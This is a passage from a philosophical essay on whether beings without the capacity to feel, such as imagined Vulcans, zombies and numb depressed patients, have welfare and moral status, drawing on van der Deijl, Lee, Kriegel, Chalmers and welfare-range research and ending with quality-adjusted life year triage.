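Suppose one of the astronomer's neighbours is a surgeon who can give it the ability to feel. If nothing can be good or bad for a Vulcan, it is hard to see how the operation could benefit it. Yet curing the woman with the record would surely benefit her, even in the last stage of her depression, when she also feels nothing. Neither of them can feel anything now, though both could after treatment. If only the woman can benefit, she must already have some capacity that the astronomer lacks.

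### Three meanings of "capacity"

As in van der Deijl's example of English and Mandarin, a person may be able to do something at once or only after learning how. A pianist with a broken wrist falls between the two, because she can't play until it heals but still knows how.

The capacity for feeling can vary in the same way. A healthy person in a dull meeting could enjoy herself at once if something funny happened. A depressed person may still have the ability to enjoy things, though her illness masks it. A Vulcan lacks that ability and could at most acquire it, if some operation could give it feelings.

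Van der Deijl uses the philosopher Russell DiSilvestro's ranking of capacities. A tree has a first-order capacity to grow leaves. A sapling's capacity is of a higher order, because the sapling has to develop first, and an acorn's is of a higher order still. The pianist with the broken wrist doesn't fit neatly into this ranking. Like the sapling, she can't use her capacity now, but she has nothing left to learn. Much of the disagreement about numb patients is about whether they are more like the pianist or the sapling.

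### Tully's vase

Suppose you drop a vase on a stone floor and it doesn't break. If someone had wrapped it in foam, the foam masked its fragility without reducing it. If there was no foam, and you find that the vase's microscopic structure changed when it became so tough, Tully thinks you would have good reason to say that it had lost its disposition to shatter. Dropping the vase again wouldn't distinguish the two cases, so you would have to look for a change in whatever made it fragile.

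Tully applies the test to people who no longer want anything. If the cause is neurological damage, he thinks the damage has radically changed or even destroyed whatever their desires depended on, so the desires are lost. Some philosophers say that depression merely masks desires. Even if that is true of most patients, his problem for desire theories remains if some patients with such damage are badly off.

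The same test should work for feeling, but it is harder to carry out on a person because a patient's depression and her capacity for feeling both involve her brain, while foam is plainly separate from a vase. A doctor who finds a change in her brain still has to work out whether it has damaged the source of feeling or is only blocking it, and nobody knows enough about that source to do this reliably. For example, Roger still found icy water awful after losing most of the brain regions that many researchers thought made pain awful.

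A correct result can also go out of date. LD at first denied having any feelings but later reported more emotion. If he had lost the capacity for feeling, he regained much of it, so such a loss need not be permanent.

A lifelong absence of feeling also doesn't prove that the capacity for it is missing. The woman born without a working sodium channel usually noticed painful heat after a drug blocked her body's own opioids, so some of her capacity for pain had probably been there all along.

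### Constanze and Peaks

Van der Deijl believes that all and only conscious beings have moral status, and he asks why consciousness should make this difference. One possible answer is that being conscious is itself good for whoever is conscious. He tests this answer with two imaginary people.

Constanze has an illness that leaves her conscious but stuck in a state whose value to her is exactly zero. She has no pleasure and no other good experiences. If being conscious is itself worth something to her, we have to suppose that some constant bad experience cancels it out. Peaks has many wonderful experiences and many horrendous ones, and they too add up to zero. If consciousness is worth 2 points a day, their days might look like this:

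*Constanze: 2 − 2 = 0*

*Peaks: 2 + 49 − 51 = 0*

Consciousness is not valuable on balance to either Constanze or Peaks. So if people matter because their consciousness is valuable to them, neither of them matters. Van der Deijl finds this hard to accept about Constanze, and he thinks that Peaks's moral status is undeniable. He thinks we would wrong Constanze by withholding a treatment that would let her have good experiences, if we could easily give it to her.

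One could reply that people matter if their lives have ever contained something good or bad for them. Peaks's life has, and so had Constanze's before she fell ill. Van der Deijl therefore changes the story so that Constanze was born in her neutral state. He thinks we would have the same reasons to treat her, for her own sake, whenever the condition began.

This change matters because it is natural to pity the Constanze who fell ill for what she has lost, while the Constanze who was born that way has lost nothing and is much more like a Vulcan. Words such as "condition" and "treatment" may also encourage readers to imagine a healthy person underneath. If Constanze's brain has everything it needs for feeling and a chemical is blocking it, she resembles the woman with the excess opioids and arguably has the capacity already. But if the necessary parts never formed, a treatment would have to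 build them.

Van der Deijl's judgement covers both possibilities, and there is some reason to agree. If two newborn babies had exactly the same neutral experiences, but one needed an injection and the other a graft of brain tissue, hardly anyone would say that only the first had a claim to treatment. But that may be because both are human babies, and people might feel differently about two Vulcans.

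### Too strict or too loose

Consciousness may matter because it gives a being the capacity for welfare, but Van der Deijl objects that this explanation fails on every interpretation of "capacity".

On a strict reading, a being must be able to have good or bad experiences now. Peaks easily meets this requirement, but Constanze and the woman in the last stage of her depression do not. Van der Deijl finds it deeply implausible that people could lose their moral status because a medical condition had taken away this immediate ability.

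On a loose reading, a being has a capacity if it could acquire the ability. Constanze then qualifies, since a treatment might work. But so does a frozen human embryo, because it could develop into a person who enjoys things, and so does an AI system that isn't conscious today but might become so as technology advances. Van der Deijl finds it implausible that either has moral status now. Many people disagree with him about embryos, but his argument doesn't depend on their agreement. The appeal to capacities was meant to explain why only conscious beings matter, and the loose reading implies that some beings that aren't conscious matter too.

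One could draw the line in between, for example at second-order or third-order capacities. Van der Deijl sees no good reason to choose one order over another and doubts that anyone could count them clearly. A better compromise appeals to internal capacities, which are the things a being can do because of its own make-up. Constanze keeps her capacity for welfare as long as the relevant parts of her brain are intact, whereas a robot that isn't conscious has no such parts. This is close to Tully's test for the vase, which also depends on the underlying structure, regardless of whether anything is currently getting in its way.

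### El's anaesthetics

Van der Deijl argues against this compromise with the case of El, who needs an operation that involves deep cuts. She has to stay conscious throughout, and her doctors offer her three ways of getting through it:

- **A local painkiller.** El will feel no pain where the surgeon cuts, but many patients become very anxious during the operation.
- **A drug that silences the brain's valence centres**, the parts that make experiences positive or negative. El's experience will almost certainly be neutral, but the drug sometimes causes lasting damage.
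- **A procedure that removes the valence centres** and puts them back afterwards in exactly the same state. It has the same effect on her experience as the drug and never goes wrong.

The drug leaves in place the internal capacity that Tully tests for, as the foam leaves the vase fragile, but the procedure removes it. If moral status depends on such a capacity, El keeps her moral status when she takes the drug and loses it for a few hours when she has the procedure. Yet her experience is the same either way, and the procedure is safer. Van der Deijl sees little reason to think that how the doctors produce the experience could make such a drastic difference.

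Van der Deijl is surely right that the surgeon should be just as careful with El during the procedure. But someone who believes in capacities can explain this. El could feel this morning and will be able to feel tonight, and the doctors are keeping her own tissue ready for her. We could say that she still has the capacity, just as she still has a coat when it is at the cleaner's. The same reasoning could cover the Constanze who fell ill, at least if she is going to recover, but not the Constanze who was born in a neutral state, so van der Deijl's argument depends more on this last case than on El's.

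### A level of welfare that happens to be zero

Van der Deijl's own explanation is that every conscious being has a level of welfare. If there is something it is like to be you, then being you is good, bad or neutral, and neutral is also a level. On this view, Constanze and Peaks have a level of welfare, and so do El, while her valence centres are in a dish, and a Neutral, the imaginary conscious being whose life contains nothing good or bad for it.

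To support this, van der Deijl imagines that you can either install a module that makes an unconscious robot conscious and gives it a wide range of experiences, good on balance, or give a Neutral a therapy that provides a similar range. Van der Deijl thinks it would be unfair to the Neutral to pass it over and create a new subject instead. Being the Neutral is neither good nor bad, but we can't sensibly ask how good it is to be the robot, because there is nothing it is like to be the robot.

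Lee defends a very similar thesis, that to be a welfare subject just is to be conscious. On his view, consciousness matters because it makes something the kind of being that can have a welfare at all. He doubts that being conscious is good in itself, so Constanze is not a problem for his view. Pleasure and other good things require consciousness, but he thinks this is not enough to explain why consciousness matters, because they also require being made of atoms, which nobody thinks is morally important.

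Lee can also explain why knowledge might not make a computer better off, even if knowledge is one of the things that make a life go well. He compares welfare to weight. An object has mass but no weight when no gravitational force acts on it. Similarly, an unconscious machine could have knowledge but no level of welfare for the knowledge to raise.

Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, thinks it more natural to start with what makes a life good and then work out who can have a good life. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make lives good or bad, then only beings capable of such experiences should count, and a Vulcan isn't one of them. Lee replies that one could equally well start with who has a welfare and use that to decide what can be good for them. Neither order is obviously correct, so this dispute alone can't settle whether Constanze and the Vulcan have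 a welfare.

Van der Deijl and Lee must also address people who are unconscious. Suppose El's doctors change their minds and give her a general anaesthetic. For the next hour she has no experiences. She may have no level of welfare during that hour, in which case van der Deijl's argument implies that she has no moral status either. Or she may keep her level because she can wake up. Lee has some sympathy for the first option but calls it radical. He defends the second and leaves it to other philosophers to say what a capacity is.

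But if El counts because she can become conscious again, we need to explain why a frozen embryo, which can become conscious for the first time, doesn't count too. So we face the same choice between a strict and a loose reading, now for consciousness. If we find a rule that includes sleepers and excludes embryos, we might be able to apply it to feeling too. It could then include the numb patient and exclude the Vulcan, as Smithies wants.

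### An empty account and no account

The claim that a Vulcan's welfare is zero is interesting only if having a level of zero differs from having no level. Lee explains the difference with electric charge: a photon has a charge of zero, while the number three has no charge at all. He then imagines a conscious being called Zero, who experiences only grey, finds it neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and can't want or know anything. Lee thinks that Zero has a welfare level of zero, while a houseplant has no welfare level.

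Averages suggest that a welfare of zero is more than an absence of welfare, whereas having zero children is just not having any. If two people have welfare levels of 6 and 2, their average is 4. Adding Zero, whose welfare level is 0, lowers the average to about 2.7, but adding a houseplant leaves it at 4 because a houseplant has no welfare level to count.

The difference also affects whether we can measure a benefit:

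*benefit = level afterwards − level before*

If an operation raises the astronomer from 0 to 10, the astronomer gains 10, but if the astronomer had no level before, the gain can't be calculated because there is nothing to subtract from 10. In *Why nonexistent people do not have zero wellbeing but no wellbeing* (2013), Ori Herstein makes a similar point about people who never exist. Some philosophers have given such people a wellbeing level of zero to work out how much a person gains by coming into existence. Herstein argues that they have no level at all, and that having no level can't be compared with any level, even zero.

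In other calculations, it makes no difference whether someone has zero welfare or no welfare level at all. A person's lifetime total is the same whether she spends her last ten years at zero or dead. Ben Bradley, a philosopher who writes about the harm of death, has argued that zero welfare is merely an absence of welfare, because a person can reasonably be indifferent between not existing and lying in a permanent coma. Lee answers that two things can differ even if someone has no preference between them. For example, an empty bank account is different from no account, even if the customer doesn't care which she has.

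This explains the distinction but doesn't settle which side of it Zero belongs on. Lee considers the objection that Zero has no welfare because it can never be better or worse off. He replies with the example of Happy, whose only possible experience is a state of pleasure. Happy can't be better or worse off either, but it clearly has a welfare. Lee also counts Balanced as a welfare subject, even though it can experience only an equal mixture of pleasure and pain and so is always at zero. He then imagines a row of beings arranged from the most pleasant experience to the most unpleasant, with Zero in the middle. All the others have a welfare, and he sees no compelling reason to make an exception of Zero.

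Smithies could answer that Happy and Balanced both feel something, whereas Zero feels nothing. He could also apply Lee's distinction to feeling: an experience can have a valence of zero, as a photon has a charge of zero, or no valence at all, as the number three has no charge. Zero belongs in the row, at the middle, only if its experience of grey has a valence of zero. Lee says it is neither obviously true nor obviously false that Zero has a welfare, and he is not sure that such a being is possible. He thinks we can accept the verdict of whichever theory does best on clearer cases.

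Intuitions about examples of this kind are fragile. Bradley describes Marsha, who from birth lacks the capacity for anything good or bad in itself, and Greg, who has a normal capacity but never attains anything good or bad. Bradley puts the well-being of both at zero. A reviewer of his book *Well-being and Death* agrees about Greg but thinks Marsha has no level of well-being, because she is "utterly vegetative". Bradley's description doesn't say whether Marsha is conscious. If she is, she is very like the Constanze who was born in a neutral state, and Lee would put her at zero too. If she can never be conscious, Lee would agree with the reviewer. Bradley and the reviewer may therefore disagree because they imagined Marsha differently.

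### Giving a Vulcan feelings

In the blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status*, the philosopher Richard Chappell writes that we would have strong reason to give a Vulcan the capacity to feel, for the Vulcan's own sake, even though its welfare would probably remain at zero until then. He thinks we might also have some reason to make a zombie conscious, but only in the way that we might have some reason to bring another happy person into the world, because the zombie has no one inside it for whose sake we could act.

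Chappell considers psychological continuity an important difference. The Vulcan's thoughts and memories can carry over into its new life, so the good things in that life will happen to *it*. It could reasonably expect something wonderful to happen to it, although Chappell doubts that a being without feelings could really have the concept of something wonderful.

His argument works much better for the astronomer than for Lee's Zero. The astronomer would wake from the operation with thirty years of memories and an unfinished catalogue. Zero has only ever experienced grey. If an operation gave it a human range of experience, very little of its earlier mental life would continue, and it would be hard to say why the operation had benefited Zero rather than created somebody new. Van der Deijl would still favour Zero over the robot, because Zero is already conscious. That preference seems less obviously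 right here than when we picture the Neutral as someone like ourselves.

Continuity can't be the whole explanation, though. A zombie astronomer that became conscious would also have its old records and plans, and on some theories of mind these are memories and intentions. Chappell has to say that they don't count because the zombie had no experience, but that is close to what he set out to explain.

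Smithies's best reply to Chappell is probably that the operation, like the robot's module, creates a new welfare subject rather than benefiting an existing one. The astronomer may say afterwards that it is glad we operated. But many people are glad to have been born, and it doesn't follow that their parents did a favour to someone who already existed.

This reply is harder to accept for the astronomer than for an unborn child, because the astronomer already exists, can discuss the operation beforehand, and will remember the discussion afterwards. Smithies could concede that the operation benefits the astronomer because of the welfare it will have later. But then we would have a reason to help it for its own sake while it was still a Vulcan, which sounds much like moral status. He could instead say that being able to acquire feelings is enough for moral status, but then any Vulcan that surgery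 could help would have it. To keep his conclusion about Vulcans, he has to deny that the operation benefits the astronomer.

The astronomer might also refuse the operation because it judges that feelings would distract it from its work. If Mogensen is right about respect, operating anyway would wrong it. The capacity to feel is also not always good for the one who has it. If a rival has just deleted the catalogue, the astronomer's first strong feeling might be grief. Van der Deijl stipulates that the Neutral's new experiences will be good on balance, and Chappell also has a valuable future in mind. Without that assurance, the surgery might lower the astronomer's welfare from zero to a negative level.

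### Taking feeling away

The reverse operation turns someone who can feel into a Vulcan. If the rest of her life would have been good on balance, most theories of welfare imply that she loses a great deal. It is less clear whether she loses as much as she would by dying.

Kriegel imagines God announcing that you will become a zombie in 24 hours. Your zombie will live for 900 years, grow enormously rich and achieve your goals. Kriegel expects this to be no comfort, since you won't be there to experience any of it. God then offers instead to remove only the pleasant and unpleasant character of your experiences. You will still smell coffee, remember seeing a panda and suddenly see the answer to a problem, but none of this will please you. Kriegel thinks you would be hugely relieved, like a prisoner whose death sentence has been commuted.

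Kriegel also imagines a devil who threatens to destroy you a week or so later and replace you with a perfect replica. He thinks the threat should not matter to you if you will be a zombie by then, but that you would care a little more if you will be a Vulcan.

Smithies would probably not feel the relief, because on his view someone who loses every disposition to feel might as well have died, as far as her own good is concerned. Kriegel admits that his reaction may come from failing to imagine vividly enough what life without feeling would be like. One reason for caution is that the person hearing God's offer still has feelings, and the operation will remove them, including her relief at being spared.

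Kriegel describes another choice that suggests neutral experience has positive value. Suppose the rest of your life will be slightly more unpleasant than pleasant, and God offers to spare you this by making you a zombie now. Kriegel would decline. He concludes that experience adds value to a life apart from how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is.

But giving neutral experience even a small positive value has an awkward consequence, which Kriegel also points out. Suppose you can have either 900 years of bliss or an immortal life as a Vulcan. If a blissful year is worth *b* and a Vulcan year is worth *v*, the Vulcan life becomes the better one after

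*900 × b ÷ v years*

With *b* at 100 and *v* at 0.1, this takes 900,000 years, which an immortal being will reach. It isn't clear why later years would be worth less and less, since a Vulcan can't get bored. Kriegel would choose the bliss without hesitation. If a Vulcan year is worth zero, as Chappell thinks, the problem disappears, because no number of such years adds up to anything. But then we can no longer explain the relief at becoming a Vulcan instead of a zombie by saying that the Vulcan's life contains more good.

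Kriegel tentatively prefers a theory on which things such as being loved or achieving something can make a life better, but only if the person experiences them. Whether a Vulcan can have a good life on this theory depends on whether the experience has to be pleasant, which he leaves open.

Taking feeling away is not always a harm. El may prefer a few neutral hours to hours of terror, and hedonists have to accept that some depressed patients would be better off numb. But suppose an attacker permanently destroys the valence centres of a healthy, happy woman on Monday, and on Tuesday a surgeon could build new ones. The woman was a welfare subject when she was attacked, so even Smithies can say that the attack harmed her. He has more difficulty saying whom the surgeon would benefit on Tuesday, when she has no disposition to feel anything. He could answer that the surgeon would undo most of the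 harm to the woman who existed on Monday.

That is a good answer for her, but it relies on her past. The Constanze who was born in a neutral state may have exactly the same experience on Tuesday, and the surgeon would not have that reason to treat her. Van der Deijl thinks the surgeon has just as much reason to treat her. Anyone who agrees with him will find it difficult to refuse the astronomer the same operation if it wants one.

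The table shows whether each being has a welfare, even one of zero, according to each view. The depressed patient is in the last stage, when she feels nothing, although her capacity for feeling is only masked. El is in the middle of the procedure, with her valence centres outside her head. Van der Deijl invented Constanze and El, so the other entries in their columns are inferred from each view.

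| View | Depressed patient | Constanze | El | Vulcan from birth | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict capacity (able to feel now) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Loose capacity (able to acquire feeling) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an operation could give it feelings | Yes, if something could make it conscious and able to feel |
| Smithies | Yes | Yes if her capacity is masked, no if it is gone | Unclear | No | No |
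| Van der Deijl | Yes | Yes, at zero | Yes, at zero | Yes, perhaps at zero | No |
| Lee | Yes | Yes, at zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chappell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, stuck at zero | No |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Kriegel | Yes | Probably | Probably | Leans towards yes | No |

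## Whether the step from little feeling to none is one of degree

A surgeon who turned someone into a Vulcan would remove all her feeling at once, but feeling could also fade gradually. The best day of a person's life would become only slightly pleasant and the worst only slightly unpleasant, before feeling disappeared entirely. Chalmers bases an argument on people near the end of this process, whose pleasures and pains are all very faint. Such people may not exist, but anyone who denies that Vulcans matter as much as other humans has to say how much these people would matter.

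If beings with only a trace of feeling matter about as much as anyone, it is puzzling that losing that trace, which would hardly change their experience, could take away their moral status. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow range of feeling presumably matter much less than people with a wide one. Chalmers thinks this conclusion is obviously false and monstrous.

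### One life at four strengths

Nora is an imaginary woman whose future pleasures add up to +600 and whose future pains add up to −400. Suppose we multiply every pleasure and pain by the same factor and leave her friends, work and knowledge as they are. A hedonist would say that if she died painlessly today, she would lose the resulting balance of pleasure over pain.

| Factor | Pleasure | Pain | Balance | One bad toothache | Moral status if it requires feeling | Moral status if it requires only consciousness |
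|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +600 | −400 | +200 | −20 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | +60 | −40 | +20 | −2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 | +6 | −4 | +2 | −0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |

Nora's balance falls by 180 points in the first reduction and by only 2 in the last. Yet if moral status requires the capacity to feel, she loses that status only in the last reduction. Adding a row for 0.001 would make the final step even smaller.

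The final step does differ from the others in one way, because every earlier step preserves the order and proportions of Nora's experiences. At any factor above zero, a party that was three times as pleasant as a walk still is, and a toothache is still worse than either. At zero, no experience is more pleasant or unpleasant than another. An affective sentientist can therefore say that the last step is small in amount but removes the only thing that made some experiences better for her than others.

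Debts come in every size, but a person stops being a debtor only when they owe nothing. Nobody finds this mysterious, but nobody thinks it matters much whether a person owes a penny or nothing. Losing moral status, however, ought to matter a great deal, since it would mean that killing Nora no longer wronged her.

How people react to Nora also depends on how they picture her behaviour. At a factor of 0.01, a bad toothache feels a hundredth as unpleasant as before. If she still rushes to the dentist, something other than the strength of the feeling must be driving her. A similar problem arises for the suggestion that insects have only the faintest feelings. One could defend it by saying that an insect needs only to feel some things more strongly than others in order to choose between them. But Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* questions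 whether this is coherent, because intensity and motivation normally go together, and extreme efforts to avoid a mild pain would look pathological in a person.

So either Nora becomes listless as her feelings fade, or her drive comes partly from something other than feeling, such as her judgement that her work is important. In the second case she already resembles the Vulcan astronomer. Readers who are sure she still matters fully may be responding more to her projects than to her last trace of feeling. That would support Chalmers's conclusion about Vulcans, if a being with no feeling could have such projects.

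### Equal status and unequal interests

The claim that Nora matters as much as anyone can mean that her interests count the same as anyone else's comparable interests, or that her interests are as large as anyone else's. *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson 1999) describes the common belief that all humans have an equal basic status. Part of this belief is that comparable interests count the same, whoever has them, which leaves open whether everyone's interests are equally large. A nurse with one dose of painkiller can give it to the patient in more pain without treating the other as an inferior.

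One can write this as

*strength of a moral claim = status × size of the interest*

If Nora's status is 1, like everyone else's, her claim to have the toothache treated shrinks from 20 to 2 to 0.2 to 0. At the last step it makes no difference whether her status stays at 1 or falls to 0, because either number multiplied by zero is zero. Losing status at zero therefore doesn't make the last step any bigger, which gives a hedonist an answer to the puzzle about the last trace of feeling.

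But this leads to the conclusion that Chalmers calls monstrous. If only pleasure and pain count, a painless death deprives Nora of 200 points when her feelings are at full strength and 2 points when they are reduced by a factor of 0.01. Killing her would then be a hundredth as bad in the second case, unless something besides her loss makes killing wrong. Her equal status does little to make this conclusion more acceptable.

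Smithies is not committed to this, because on his view a being needs some disposition to feel in order to have a welfare, but other things may then add to it. Suppose that friendship and achievement are worth another 100 points to Nora and don't shrink as her feelings fade. Her remaining life is then worth 300, 120, 102 and finally 0, because she has no welfare once she has no disposition to feel. The puzzle returns because she loses 102 points when only 2 points of feeling disappear.

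Smithies could say that friendship is worth less to Nora the less it pleases her. That would remove the sudden drop, but then people who feel little would again have little to lose. His theory seems to imply either that the value of friendship drops suddenly when feeling is gone or that it declines gradually as feeling does.

The step from little feeling to none may be better understood as a sharp drop than as a difference of degree. A good novel is no worse for being read by a dim lamp, but nobody can read it in the dark. Similarly, a being might need some feeling, however faint, before friendship or achievement can be good for it. Chalmers, who gives this role to consciousness, can still ask why feeling should have it too, and the comparison with the lamp gives no reason.

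If Mogensen is right that the wrongness of killing depends mainly on a person's authority over her own life, killing Nora is about as wrong when her feelings are at 0.01 or zero as when they are at full strength. This view therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to exclude Vulcans.

### Thresholds

Philosophers have faced a similar problem about reason. Many believe that persons are equals because they can reason and act on principles. But some people can do this better than others, so it is hard to see why the better reasoners don't have a higher status. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed a solution based on what he called a range property.

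Location varies continuously, but a house on the edge of a city is in the city just as much as the town hall is. Rawls's range property is moral personality. To have it, a person needs, each to some minimum degree, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. He thought the overwhelming majority of people would qualify, and he included those with the potential to develop these capacities, such as children.

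Critics doubt that Rawls gave good reasons for choosing this property or for ignoring differences above the minimum. Christiano (2014) objects that if a capacity is valuable enough to give people their status, having more of it should be even more valuable. Andersson (2022), in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, replies that the critics overlook how limited Rawls's question was. Rawls asked only who is entitled to fair terms in a system of social cooperation, so it makes sense to look for the capacities people need to take part. Andersson also argues that differences above the minimum depend on morally arbitrary factors, which shouldn't affect anyone's status.

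An affective sentientist could treat the capacity to feel as a range property, with any capacity above zero inside the range. Zero is at least a less arbitrary boundary than a particular level of reasoning. But Andersson's justification doesn't apply here, because faint feelings don't obviously make anyone better at cooperating. If anything, that justification favours the Vulcan astronomer, which could understand an agreement and keep it. Rawls also requires a "normally effective desire" to act justly, so whether the astronomer qualifies depends partly on the old dispute about whether Vulcans have desires. Rawls never said that all moral status comes from moral personality, and it can't, since dogs have moral status but no sense of justice as he understands it.

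Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, argues that a person's moral or political status is, and should be, a social construction that depends on the range property and not directly on the varying capacities beneath it. This gives a community a reason not to grade its members by how well they reason or how much they enjoy life. It is less useful for deciding whether a Vulcan is a member, because people who construct the status could extend it to Vulcans too.

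Christiano sees two ways to respond to unequal capacities. One is to accept that people are unequal in one respect and equal in another. The other is to treat differences above a threshold like differences in natural talent, which don't affect status but do call for some redistribution. Applied to feeling, the second response means that Nora, at 0.1, has worse luck and may have a claim to extra help, which is almost the reverse of saying that she matters less.

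### Faint consciousness and none

Chalmers's own view faces the same dilemma if we imagine all of Nora's experience weakening, not only her pleasures and pains. Colours, thoughts and the sense of acting become fainter until they are barely present, and then they vanish, leaving her a zombie whose behaviour hasn't changed. Chalmers would save one conscious human over five zombies, so he seems to believe that the final step makes an enormous difference. If he says instead that Nora matters less and less as her experience fades, he has to explain why drowsy people don't matter less than alert ones.

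Chalmers could answer that consciousness is either present or absent, and that only what a person experiences can be faint or vivid. This may be true, but an affective sentientist can similarly say that an experience either feels good or bad to some extent or doesn't. Chalmers could also make the drop in moral status smaller, since he is open to zombies having some. But he is attracted to the view that conscious thought raises partial status to full status, and that view has a second boundary, between a creature with one faint conscious thought and a creature with none.

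Kammerer argues that there is sometimes no fact about whether a creature is conscious, even when all the physical facts about it are known, because nothing settles whether its inner processes are similar enough to ours. But moral status, he says, must be determinate, because otherwise moral decisions would depend on arbitrary choices about words. Feeling is a form of consciousness, so his argument is as much a problem for the boundary affective sentientists draw as for Chalmers's.

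Van der Deijl objects that moral status is all-or-nothing while capacities come in degrees. His objection is about how remote a capacity is, but it also applies to how strong someone's feelings can be. On his view, Nora keeps her moral status when her feelings reach zero, because she is still conscious and so still has a level of welfare. The table would then show no sudden drop in moral status at zero feeling. But he draws a sharp line at consciousness, so he faces the same question about a person whose whole experience fades.

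The dilemma therefore gives no special reason to reject a boundary at feeling. Chalmers's case gets stronger support from his judgement that it would be terrible to kill a Vulcan, and from the difficulty of explaining why faint feeling should make friendship or knowledge good for someone.

### Comparing the feelings of different species

Researchers face a practical version of this problem when they try to decide how much help different animals should get, since one species may have much stronger feelings than another. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* distinguishes an animal's capacity for welfare, which is how good or bad its life can be, from its moral status, which is the degree to which its welfare matters. A honey bee could have the same moral status as a human and still have a much smaller capacity for welfare.

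Rethink Priorities uses honey bees to illustrate this. If the worst thing a bee could feel were like stubbing a toe, and the best like eating a decent banana, improving its experiences wouldn't produce large gains in welfare. If its ordinary pains were worse than the worst human migraine, the gains could be very large.

Its report distinguishes three ranges. The realized range is the difference between the best and worst experiences an individual actually has. The possible range covers the best and worst it could have, and the characteristic range covers what is common for its species. In one invented example, pigs and chickens can both in principle feel anything from −100 to +100, but pigs commonly range from −90 to +90 and chickens only from −10 to +10. Each point outside an animal's characteristic range takes ten times as many resources to produce as a point inside. Raising a pig from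 0 to +50 would take 50 units of resources, and raising a chicken by the same amount would take 410. Helping the pig would therefore usually take fewer resources, even though the two animals have the same possible range.

Nobody has a good objective measure of how intense an animal's feelings are. The report suggests that evolution is unlikely to have produced a species whose feelings are all extremely faint, because such feelings would do little to make an animal avoid injury or seek a mate. Feelings that were always overwhelming would also be a disadvantage, because they would interfere with decisions. Humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity. This reasoning is about what natural selection tends to produce, so it doesn't rule out an individual whose feelings are very faint because of illness or an unusual gene.

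Rethink Priorities later estimated differences between species in its Moral Weight Project. As Fischer explains in *Don’t Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, the project used other capacities as indirect evidence of how strongly an animal can feel. It also assumed hedonism. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* defends this assumption partly by arguing that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on other theories too, so a different theory would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten.

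That may be a reasonable approximation for pigs and chickens, but it fails for a Vulcan. A hedonist gives the Vulcan a welfare range of zero, while someone who counts achievement might give it a large one, and multiplying zero by ten still gives zero. The approximation may also fail for Nora at 0.01, since feeling could then be a small part of what is good for her. We can compare intensities to estimate how much feeling is at stake, but this assumes an answer to the question Vulcans raise, which is whether anything besides feeling can be good for someone.

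Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show how far one can get from a principle that many utilitarians accept, that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure, pain and similar states. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of the average human's capacity, together they have as much as

*10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³ humans*

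which is over a thousand times the number of people alive. One of the two philosophers is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, and the other would rather change any principle that implies this. The principle also has an uncomfortable consequence within our own species, because it gives Nora at 0.01 a hundredth of the concern owed to other people.

They contrast two principles that the philosopher Jeff Sebo takes seriously. The first is that equal interests count equally, which allows beings with smaller interests to count for less overall. The second is that all beings with moral status have an equal stake in life, so the best possible elephant life matters no more than the best possible ant life. On the second principle, Nora counts fully at any strength of feeling above zero, but so does an ant, if ants have moral status. Two ants on a trolley track would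 then outweigh one human stranger. Few people who want to protect Nora's equality will want to rely on a principle with that result.

In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar rejects the view that we may ignore small benefits to low-welfare species when some of the most significant human goods are at stake. He imagines a species whose welfare range vastly exceeds ours. Compared with its joys and miseries, falling in love or losing a child might look as slight as a bee's banana or stubbed toe looks to us. We would not want its members to ignore our interests merely because theirs were larger, and Nora could make the same objection if we ignored hers.

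### What follows for people with depression

Depression usually dulls pleasure more than distress, so most people with depression are not much like Nora, whose pleasures and pains shrink together. A patient who has felt almost nothing this month has a narrow realized range of feeling, but her possible range may be as wide as ever.

If comparable interests count equally, a depressed patient's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in anyone else, and if she has few pleasures, she may have less to distract her from it. If her pain is fainter, she may need less relief for the same injury, but so may anyone whose pain is fainter. Rethink Priorities quotes a review which found that the same mild stimulus can feel intense to one person and be barely noticeable to another. A doctor needs to find out how much she hurts, since her flat voice is a poor guide, and to treat a wound even if it doesn't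 hurt.

Killing a depressed person is not a lesser wrong either, unless its wrongness depends only on how happy she would have been. Even someone who believed that would have to consider her whole future, not just the months when she is ill. Affective sentientists can reject that view and hold that she has full moral status because she still has the capacity to feel, and that killing her is wrong for the same reasons as killing anyone else.

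Unequal treatment is harder to avoid when a hospital can't save everyone. Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years:

*benefit = years gained × quality of life in those years*

Quality of life is scored from 0 (no better than being dead) to 1 (full health). Suppose two people need the same scarce heart operation, and each would live ten more years with it. One is otherwise healthy, with a quality of 0.9, and the other has long-term depression, with a quality of 0.5. The operation produces 9 quality-adjusted years for the first and 5 for the second, so a hospital that maximises the total will save the first.

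The philosopher John Harris called this kind of result double jeopardy in 1987. Illness or disability has already made one patient's life worse, and it also keeps her from getting the treatment that would keep her alive. Each quality-adjusted year counts the same whoever lives it, so nobody has assigned her a lower status. The objection is important here because a hospital can give equal weight to equal interests and still regularly choose to save people who enjoy life more.

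Peter Singer and colleagues defended the method in 1995. They argued that people who didn't know whether they would be ill or healthy would choose to save those with more to gain, since this would give each of them the best prospects. Harris thought that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to be saved, however good their lives are. His view fits most people's reaction to the heart patients better. But depression can temporarily take away the wish to live, so a defender of his view should not let the patient's claim depend on what she wants at her lowest point.

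The calculation also changes if she can recover. Suppose that treatment for her depression would raise her quality of life to 0.9 after two years. The heart operation then gives her

*(2 × 0.5) + (8 × 0.9) = 8.2 quality-adjusted years*

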